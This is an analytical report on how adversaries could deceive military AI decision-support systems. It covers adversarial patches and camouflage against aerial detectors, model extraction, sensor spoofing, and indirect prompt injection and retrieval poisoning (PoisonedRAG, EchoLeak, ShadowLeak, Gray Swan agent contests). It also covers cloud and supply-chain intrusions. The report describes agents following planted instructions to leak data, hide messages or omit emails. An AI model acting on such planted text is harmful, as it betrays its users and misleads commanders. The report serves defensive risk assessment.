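| Camera height | Views tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
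| 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

Across all heights, the success rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. It was 12.7% over the whole test set, but a plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, so much of the effect came from covering part of the vehicle. Object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles as Maven's do, were even harder to deceive. Against the four detectors in the study, the optimised decal never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

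The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that corresponded to real heights. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was lower, at 12.1%, so the result is compatible with a decal that works as well as the simulation predicted. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

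The best evidence that patches work on real cars is still Du, Chen and colleagues' *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor window, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They also tried strips laid on the ground around a car. The detector's average confidence that an object was present fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. Whether this hides a car depends on the confidence threshold the operator sets for reporting an object. With a starting confidence of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the detector still reports the car after a 25% cut, to 0.68, but misses it after an 80% cut, to 0.18.

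Du and colleagues designed their patches using the detector itself and photographs of the street and car park where they tested them, two advantages an enemy might lack. They also didn't print a random pattern for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns on the roof cut confidence by 29% in one scene and 51% in the other, so some of the outdoor effect may not have come from the patches' design. Woo and Lee also found that random patterns had an effect in digital tests. An optimised roof patch cut the mAP from 56 to 6, and a random one cut it to 20. Their table of physical results repeats Du and colleagues' measurements, so their 2026 paper does not add a second outdoor trial.

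Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, got the opposite result. They fixed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked, although in digital tests their larger patches had cut one detector's mAP from 71 to 2 and another's from 45 to zero.

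Patch size probably explains much of the difference. Hartnett and colleagues designed one patch using satellite images in which it would have covered a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed version. Shrinking a digital patch or its background to 89.5% of its original size cancelled the patch's effect, and the team trained only one of its patches to tolerate changes of scale. Du and colleagues, by contrast, matched the digital patch to its printed size and filmed from half the height or less. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not seriously threaten overhead detectors "at least not with current models and attack methodologies". Their trial shows how easily such an attack fails, but a better-prepared attacker would have avoided this error of scale.

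Newer work avoids the problem of a small roof patch by covering the whole vehicle with a pattern. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) wrapped a 1:18 scale car in camouflage designed in a driving simulator, and reports success rates of 66%, 73% and 71% against three groups of detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car in front of projected scenes. The detector missed the car in every test image, but there were few images. Neither experiment tested a full-size vehicle under mud, dust and changing light.

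### Nets, branches and tyres

An adversary can use ordinary camouflage without knowing anything about the model. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested its effect at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the AutoDetect experiments. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 mAP on test pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real pictures of vehicles under branches, nets or special multi-spectral covers.

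Those pictures are mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remains plainly visible. The detector mainly lost the ability to tell one tracked, turreted vehicle from another. A commander could therefore mistake a howitzer for a tank, rather than miss the vehicle entirely. The team then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered a little under half of the loss.

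Russia's practice of covering bombers with car tyres is the best-known sign that a military may have adapted its concealment to computer vision. Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings, according to The Defense Post. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remarks as American confirmation of the tactic's purpose.

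The photographs establish that Russia laid out the tyres, and Moore's remark shows that a senior American technologist found the explanation credible. But his remark is an outsider's account of Russian intentions. Central Command is responsible for the Middle East rather than Ukraine, and Moore cited no test and no missile that had missed. The War Zone's earlier article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, says the tactic's effectiveness is unknown and suggests that the tyres might also break up an aircraft's infrared signature. Business Insider reports that other observers thought the tyres were physical shields.

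A missile seeker also works differently from an AI-DSS. An image-matching seeker compares its camera image with a stored reference picture, so anything that breaks up the expected outline can spoil the match. A learned detector may be more or less easily confused, depending on its training pictures. The results with nets and branches make it plausible that tyres would confuse a detector trained without pictures of them. They also suggest that the effect would shrink once developers added such pictures to the training set.

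### Learning about a model from outside

The strongest patches above came from researchers who could inspect the model. Alhajjar calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the model and has to gather information in other ways.

The most direct way to copy a model is to query it repeatedly. If the two-feature detector reveals its score, three queries are enough to recover its weights and constant. The lorry scores 0.4. Raising *x*₁ by 0.1 lifts the score to 0.8, so the first weight must be 4. Raising *x*₂ by 0.1 instead lowers the score to 0.1, so the second weight must be −3. These weights and the original score give the constant, −0.5. A neural network takes far more queries, and more still if it returns only labels. Kiribuchi and colleagues use the term "model extraction" for copying a model through its answers, and they treat it separately from attacks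 that use those answers to infer what was in the training data.

An enemy normally cannot query Maven. The system has so many users that an enemy could conceivably steal an account, but thousands of odd queries would stand out. From outside, the enemy could watch which vehicles are struck and which survive. That feedback is slow and expensive, and it reflects the choices of analysts and commanders as well as the model's output.

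An attacker can avoid querying the real model by training a similar one as a substitute, designing the deception against it and hoping that the deception also works on the real model. If the attacker's version of the two-feature detector had weights of 3 and −2, the values would be wrong but the signs would be right. The attacker would still lower *x*₁ and raise *x*₂, and the real detector would miss the lorry. If the substitute had the second sign wrong, the attacker would lower both features. The real score would then be 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the detector would still find the lorry.

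An attack designed against one model transfers best to another when both rely on the same features. This is more likely when the models share training data or a starting model, and military developers often start from public models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, designed camouflage-like clothing patterns to deceive one version of the YOLO detector. In digital images, one pattern cut that version's average precision for finding people from 0.70 to 0.26. The patterns also worked on other YOLO versions, with an average drop of about 0.37, although the most resistant version lost only 0.18. Swapping the colours largely removed the effect, and nobody has tested the patterns on real cloth.

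Attacks transfer erratically between less closely related models. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal against one pixel-labelling model and one detector, then tried it on others. It succeeded 14.7% of the time on the pixel-labelling model it was designed for, 77.5% on another and 1.7% on a third. An attacker who cannot test against the real system would not know which of these results to expect.

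Captured equipment could remove some of that uncertainty. A drone or missile that recognises targets by itself carries a model on board. Anyone who recovered the weapon intact could query the model in private as often as they liked, and could extract its weights unless encryption protected them. This is an inference from how such devices work, and it applies less to an AI-DSS, whose models mostly run in data centres. A captured drone would help against those models only if its own model resembled them.

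An attacker gains the most by stealing the model's weights, because they can then run every calculation used in the white-box experiments. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists espionage and hacking aimed at weights among the ways to attack military AI. The list comes from a foresight study by the Atlantic Council and NATO's chief scientist's office, based on documents, expert interviews and a workshop, so it describes possibilities more than incidents. Retraining makes a stolen copy less useful because it moves the decision boundary, although attacks on the old version may still transfer to the new one.

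The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, judges that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with normal protections, though they may succeed if they are developed on a more accessible model and also work on the target. It warns that a leaked training or test set can help an adversary find weaknesses, even if nobody alters the data. The US research agency DARPA runs a programme called SABER, in which red teams attack battlefield AI to find out which attacks work outside the laboratory.

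### False positions, blinded sensors and decoys

A model can label an image correctly and still mislead its users if the sensor's other data, such as its position, are false. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Those signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with altered timing (spoofing). Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false delay of one microsecond on one satellite's signal makes that satellite seem 300 metres further away.

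If a drone with a spoofed GPS signal photographs a lorry, the detector may identify the lorry correctly while the system places it at the wrong location. Fusion software may then fail to connect the lorry with a call intercepted from its true location, or may connect it with unrelated reports from the false one. Jamming is easier to notice because the position disappears instead of shifting. Kunertova cites GPS jamming and communications blackouts in Ukraine as already shaping the fighting, but the effect on an AI-DSS described here is an inference.

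An adversary can also blind a sensor, for instance by shining a laser into a camera, or cut the link that carries its data. Both are availability attacks on a single source. A decision system may then keep displaying the last known position of a lorry that has since driven away. Unless the software marks the difference, an empty patch of map could mean either that nothing is there or that no one can see the area.

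An adversary can use decoys without attacking any electronics. If an inflatable launcher looks like a real one, a detector that labels it a launcher has classified the image correctly, and a human analyst may agree. An adversarial patch can also create false detections, but Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap, low-tech ways of hiding and faking vehicles already exist. A patch is worth using only if it works better than a net or a plywood lorry. The National Academies' study lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the methods open to an adversary who has failed to break into the network. Automation increases the scale of the deception, because software that searches every image will also find every decoy and list each one as a candidate target.

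### Data that fits no category

Detectors also fail on things they have never seen. A typical classifier turns its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*s*) over all the labels)

Suppose the model can label objects only as lorries, tanks or cars, and an odd wooden structure produces raw scores of 2, 0 and −1. The formula converts these to 84% for lorry, 11% for tank and 4% for car. None of the labels is right, but the percentages must total 100% (allowing for rounding), so the result looks like a fairly confident detection of a lorry. Developers can add an "unknown" category or a test for unusual inputs, but the National Academies' study found that models cannot robustly detect data outside the range they were trained on.

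Kunertova warns that flooding decision-support systems with noisy or "nonpatternable" data, meaning data with no pattern a model can use, could leave commanders with a less clear picture than before. An adversary could do this without knowing how the model works, by producing enough strange objects, signals or messages.

If a system refers doubtful cases to people, an adversary can try to overload them. For example, a system might process 20,000 images a day and refer 2% of them, or 400, to analysts who can check 500. If the enemy scatters enough odd objects to add 1,000 doubtful images a day, the analysts face 1,400 cases and fall 900 further behind every day. They can raise the threshold for referral and let more errors through, or keep it and look at real targets late. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model take unusual amounts of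 time or power, so an attacker could slow the software as well as the staff. Flooding an AI-DSS is still a scenario from expert studies rather than a documented attack, but unlike a tailored patch, it does not need a pattern that keeps working across distances, angles and weather conditions.

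## How can planted text mislead a language model that advises commanders?

An adversary may be able to mislead a language model just by publishing or sending text that the model later reads. This can be easier than fooling a detector, which usually requires changing what a sensor records. The text can contain a false claim that the model repeats, or hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. Both methods work without altering the model's weights, unlike poisoning its training data. Nearly all the evidence comes from civilian products, laboratory experiments and public contests.

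### Why a model follows instructions in a document

When an officer asks an AI assistant a question, the software usually joins three pieces of text: the developer's standing instructions (*s*), the officer's question (*u*) and any documents it has fetched (*d*). With *w* again standing for the weights, the model calculates

next token = *f*(*s* + *u* + *d*, *w*)

where + means placing one text after another. The software adds the predicted token to the end and runs the model again. All three pieces go through the same calculation. Developers can put labels around *d* and train the model to treat everything inside them as information only. But the labels are just more tokens, and the training produces a tendency, which a cleverly written document may overcome.

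Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects, say, a name. Developers can fix it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation. In one of the article's examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

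David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. OpenAI conceded this the same month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) calls prevention "impossible in the general case", though he adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. His stronger claim may not hold for future designs that process instructions and data separately.

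### From a planted report to a staff finding

Suppose a logistics officer asks an assistant which bridges on a supply route can carry heavy lorries. All of them can, but an adversary has set up a fake local news site and posted a short report that one bridge is closed for repairs.

1. The software converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the few documents closest to the question. This measures relevance rather than truth, and the false report is highly relevant.
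2. The model receives the false report along with some genuine ones and writes that the bridge is closed. If no genuine report mentions that bridge, nothing contradicts the claim.
3. The officer pastes the sentence into a route plan and leaves out the name of the news site.
4. A planner reads the closure as the logistics staff's own finding and sends the lorries the long way round.

The model worked as intended here, accurately summarising a false document. A human researcher might also have trusted the document, or might have become suspicious because the news site was only a week old.

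The adversary could also use hidden instructions to try to make the model ignore reports that the bridge is open, or omit the source. Defenders can look for such instructions, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which detectors caught them with few false alarms. A detector that looks for instructions would find none in a plain false statement.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

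Zou and colleagues measured how much planted text an attacker needs. They picked questions, chose a false answer to each, and added five planted texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The five texts for each question equalled about 0.0002% of the store, and the language model gave the chosen answer to 97% of the questions. They didn't need to read the store or query the model or the software that fetches documents.

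The size of the store gives little protection because the model never sees most of it. If the software fetches five texts and all five are false, the other 2.7 million have no effect on the answer. Protection depends on how many accurate texts on the subject could fill those five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts fetched. An adversary would struggle to outnumber accurate reports about a capital city's main airport, but could much more easily outnumber the single genuine report that mentions a rural bridge.

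The 97% figure comes from general-knowledge questions. The team put the false texts into the store themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to get five texts into a collection that a military staff curates. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might detect a document that contradicts its training data, but this would not help with events that happened after its training.

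### How permissions increase the damage

Planted text can cause a language model to write a false summary, leak information or take an unwanted action. The permissions that staff give the model determine which of these an adversary can cause and how far the damage spreads.

| The model can | False summary | Leaked information | Unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| read one document that the user supplies | One user gets a wrong summary | Little to leak | None |
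| also search a shared store or the web | Everyone whose question fetches the planted text may get it | Web searches may reveal what the staff are asking about | None |
| also read the user's email and files | The false claim appears beside genuine internal reports | Anything the user can open, if there is a way out | None |
| also send messages and change records | The false claim enters records that other people and models use | The model can send the files itself | Cancelled orders, deleted files, false requests |

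David C suggests judging a model by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. By that standard, an assistant that can only draft a supply request is much safer than one that can submit it. An assistant with permission to write records can also make a false summary last longer. If it saves the false bridge closure in a route database, the claim will stay there after the adversary takes down the news site.

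### EchoLeak

The best-documented leak from a deployed product involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, reported it privately and later named it EchoLeak. According to the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an outsider only had to send an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions in it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to fetch that email, Copilot put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send them to the attacker's server.

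The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the message. Microsoft had installed several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions, and Aim's demonstration got past all of them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak was a working demonstration against a real product, not a known theft, although Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

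That paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. It worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The attack sent the stolen data from the AI company's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring only its own network could have missed the theft.

In both cases the attacker needed only the victim's email address, not an account on the AI system. On a military network with no outside connection, the same instructions could not send data out, but they could still distort a summary.

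### Agents under attack

Two contests run by Gray Swan, a security company, provide the largest public record of attacks on AI agents (models that can use tools). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

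Indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside data, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks typed into the chat. For leaks of private information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%, where a successful attack could do the most damage.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second contest, in which contestants used only indirect attacks and had to hide them from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message makes the assistant mark a note about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking answer and has no reason to search for what is missing. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success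 rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This figure is not directly comparable with 27.1%, because the first contest counted successes per session and the second counted them per attempt. Per attempt, about 3.4% of all attacks, including the weaker direct ones, succeeded in the first contest, and 3.2% succeeded in the second. The contests also used different tasks and models, so their results cannot show how much models had improved.

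Contestants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real adversary would lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. An enemy who writes to a headquarters, for example, cannot see what its staff have asked their assistant.

An enemy can keep trying, though. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

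1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In another Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, predicts success rates of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are not independent, because some tasks resist every version of an attack. Even so, a low success rate per email gives little protection to a headquarters that receives hundreds of emails from strangers.

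### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist these attacks much better, at least in their developers' tests. For its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested models against 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest. The chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and between 20.0% and 43.9% for OpenAI's three GPT 5.6 models.

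Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals', but it tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that improved their results. Developers' separate reports are harder to compare. For example, VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks that arrive through connected services.

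A model that resists attacks in one setting may fail in another. Claude Mythos 5 resisted the Gray Swan attacks almost as well as Opus 5, with 2.6% succeeding within 15 attempts. But when the models operated a web browser without safeguards, professional attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced both figures to zero across 129 scenarios, but those safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products. An armed force that runs a model inside its own software without them would have to build and test equivalents.

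*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports that other attacks still succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, just as Anthropic has one in showing that it has fixed them.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude in Maven with rival models that may be easier to mislead, since the models it removed resisted planted text best in Anthropic's comparison. But it is not publicly known which versions now run on military networks or what safeguards surround them, so the civilian scores are only a rough guide.

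### False stories written for chatbots

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the pro-Russian Pravda network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Hershkovitz counts the network among his poisoning cases. Its roughly 150 websites publish nothing original and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reports.

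The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Commentators call the tactic "LLM grooming". False stories can reach a model through its training data or through a web search when a user asks a question, and the 33% figure does not separate the two.

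NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network was pushing, so the figure does not mean that a third of all chatbot answers about Ukraine contain Russian propaganda. Critics of the audit think it overstates the threat from hostile manipulation. They see a lack of trustworthy coverage of some topics as the bigger problem, because it leaves chatbots with little else to cite. Lawfare, a national-security publication, calls such gaps "data voids".

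Military staff often ask about places and events that few reliable sources cover, such as a village near the front or a convoy seen that morning. The retrieval experiments suggest that planted text works best on these questions, because there are few accurate texts to outnumber. The critics may still be right about ordinary users, who mostly ask about well-covered subjects.

### Open sources and classified reports

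Open-source intelligence is vulnerable to planted text because analysts gather it from news, social media and other public material, which anyone can add to. Planting a false claim in classified reporting is harder, as is poisoning classified training data. Classified reports also normally record where their information came from, which gives analysts a way to check a surprising claim.

Maven runs on classified networks but also draws on social media, so a planted post could reach a model there as ordinary data. If an analyst then put the model's summary into a secret report, readers might trust the summary more than they would have trusted the post. This is an inference from how the systems work, since no public account describes such a case.

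### GenAI.mil and military agents

The largest known military deployment of general-purpose language models is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for office work and similar tasks. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's. Neither figure measures how many people use it to prepare operational decisions.

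Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information, so a leak today would not normally expose classified files.

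Gemini on GenAI.mil bases its answers partly on Google Search results. At the launch, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said this would make answers more reliable and reduce invented ones. It probably does, but it also lets anyone whose page ranks well in a search influence the answer. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members have worried that stored Google results could corrupt the platform's data. CamoGPT, another military chatbot, can process secret material but cannot access the web, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Text planted on a web page therefore cannot reach CamoGPT directly, though a user could still load a document containing planted text.

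Agents that can use tools could turn planted text into action. Harper reports that personnel had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. A later page sponsored by Google, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, puts the total at more than half a million. These counts are a poor measure of the danger unless we also know what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that formats memos can cause little harm, but if an agent reads suppliers' emails and updates orders for spare parts, an outsider could use an email to change an order, and the change would look like the agent's normal work.

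Agents that read one another's output could also spread a planted instruction. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injected text that copies itself from agent to agent. A staff that gives each agent narrow permissions could still be vulnerable if an agent that reads outside email can message one that is allowed to change records.

When GenAI.mil launched, experts warned that an intruder who took over an account or workstation could use prompt injection for espionage, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*. EchoLeak did not require taking over either one. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), written for US state and local governments, says that hostile groups are already testing such attacks to steal information and access networks. None of these sources reports a successful injection against GenAI.mil, but its models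 will soon handle more valuable material. Mazol said the Pentagon will extend them to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which protect some of its most closely held projects.

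## How does an intrusion into a shared cloud or supplier reach a military system?

An intruder with administrator control of the cloud where a language model runs can open the cloud's data, replace its software or switch it off, whereas a planted document can mislead the model only if the model reads it. Armed forces share clouds, login services and software packages with many other users, and outside companies build and maintain most of them, so one intrusion can reach many systems. The evidence about real military systems is better for these intrusions than for poisoning or evasion, and it includes a 2026 breach of the US Air Force's main cloud. No public account yet shows an intruder using this route to change the output of an AI-DSS.

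### Six shared layers

Suppose an air force runs three programs in a commercial cloud. One ranks targets, one tracks munitions and one schedules aircraft repairs. A different company wrote each one, and their users think of them as separate, but all three may depend on the same six layers.

| Shared layer | What it does | What someone who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Checks who users are and vouches for them to each program | Sign in to all three programs as a real user |
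| Control plane | Lets administrators manage accounts, permissions and running services | Copy data, change permissions, replace or stop programs |
| Software updates | Carry new code from a vendor to its customers | Send hostile code to every customer that installs the update |
| Open-source packages | Supply ready-made code that many programs include | Put hostile code into all of those programs |
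| Contractors | Build and run systems, often with powerful accounts | Use those accounts on every system the contractor runs |
| Remote support staff | Diagnose and repair faults from elsewhere | Run a harmful command during what looks like a routine repair |

After checking a password, an identity service gives the user a token, a digitally signed pass that other programs accept for a limited time. Those programs check the signature instead of asking for the password again. In 2023, Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens, so they could read email at the US State Department and other organisations without the victims' passwords.

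The control plane is the administrative layer of a cloud. An analyst who opens the target-ranking program sees only what that program allows. An administrator in the control plane can bypass the program and copy the disk that holds its data, give an account new permissions or start a different version of the software. Administrators do these things every day, so an intruder's changes may look like ordinary maintenance.

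An intruder with access to the control plane could copy an AI-DSS's model weights or replace them with a tampered model's. The intruder could also add false documents directly to the database that a language model retrieves from, instead of publishing them and hoping that the software fetches them, or could shut down the whole service. These possibilities are an inference from how clouds work. Careful design limits what an intruder could do, for example by giving each administrator account power over only one program.

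Software updates are dangerous because customers have good reason to install them quickly. A vendor's digital signature proves that an update came from the vendor, but not that the vendor's systems were free of intruders. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. Up to 18,000 customers, including several US government departments, installed the updates, but the intruders explored only a small fraction of those networks.

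An attacker can also start further up the supply chain, with code that volunteers maintain. In 2024, a contributor hid an entry point in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, after spending about two years earning the trust of the small open-source project behind it. An engineer noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long and exposed the entry point before most users had installed the affected version.

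Shared software also gives all its customers the same accidental flaws. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, Microsoft's analysis showed Chinese hackers exploiting weaknesses in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, by 7 July 2025, a day before the company released a patch. AI has since made such flaws much easier to find. A later ProPublica story, reprinted on Techdirt's *Renee Dudley* page, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April 2026 alone. Microsoft was looking for bugs to fix, but the model found them faster than the company's engineers could write patches. An attacker with a comparable model could find some of the same bugs before they are patched.

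### Three programs and one login

A component on which several apparently separate systems rely is a common dependency. Suppose that each of the air force's three programs is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose all three need the same login service, which is down 0.5% of the time. When it fails, nobody can sign in to any of them, so all three are unavailable together at least 0.5% of the time. That is about 44 hours a year, or 5,000 times as long.

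The programs need not look any less reliable than before. Each can still be down 1% of the time in total if the login service causes half of that and the program's own faults cause the rest. The chance that all three are down is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025³ ≈ 0.0050001

The first term is the chance that the login service fails. The second is the chance that the login service works but all three programs fail independently, which is too small to matter. Improving the programs, or adding a fourth that used the same login, would therefore do almost nothing to prevent a joint failure.

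A shared login matters to a commander who relies on one program as a backup for another, because the programs are more likely to be down at the same time. When one of the three programs is down, the chance that the other two are also down is 0.01% if the programs are independent and 50% if they share a login.

These percentages cover accidental failures. An attacker chooses what to attack, and the login service is an obvious choice because everything else stops when it fails. Its past reliability is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

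Shared dependencies can lead to wrong data as well as outages. Data fusion may compare a satellite image, an intercepted call and a social media post, for example. If one administrator account controls the storage for all three, an intruder with access to that account could alter them so that they agree.

### The Cloud One breach

The US Air Force started Cloud One, its main cloud platform, in 2017 to host its software in one place, using computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached the platform, citing five anonymous sources (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three of the sources described the breach itself, and two of those three said that staff had discovered it during an upgrade in the month or so before the report.

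Scores of applications run on Cloud One, many of them for office tasks such as pay and personnel records. Two are closer to military operations. Cloud-Based Command and Control combines air defence radar and other data feeds from across North America. The Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations around the world.

One source told Reuters that the intruders had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. The source compared the control plane to a universal remote that intruders could in theory use to check the status of military aircraft or track the movement of spare parts. It is unclear whether they did so, and Reuters could not identify the vulnerability.

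It is also unclear which control plane the source meant. Each of the four providers has its own, and a platform that combines them normally has a management layer above them. An intruder in one provider's control plane might reach only the applications that run there, but an intruder in the layer above could reach far more, and using several providers would then give little protection.

The disruption Reuters describes came after the discovery. The Air Force paused moving more back-office applications to Cloud One. Personnel could not update the applications already there, so they could not apply fixes at a time when companies across the industry were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Some users also lost their administrator rights. Reuters does not say who ordered these measures, but they look like attempts to contain the intruders. If so, the response reduced availability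 more visibly than the attack had.

A day later, the Associated Press published a much calmer account. Its single anonymous source, quoted in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), called the breach a minor nuisance that had affected no classified or mission-critical system. The source said that hackers had entered in early 2026 and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had since mitigated the threat. The White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council were still investigating.

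Both accounts could be true. Cloud One hosts a command-and-control application, but the hackers may never have accessed it, or officials may define "mission-critical" too narrowly to include it. The reassuring claim and the alarming one about the control plane each depend on one unnamed person.

| Question | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Did hackers enter Cloud One? | Yes, according to three sources who spoke to Reuters and one who spoke to AP; the Air Force has not confirmed it |
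| Did they reach the control plane? | One Reuters source says so |
| Did they affect classified or mission-critical systems? | AP's source says they did not |
| Who were they? | Not established |
| Did they steal data? | Not established |
| Did they affect any AI tool? | Not established |

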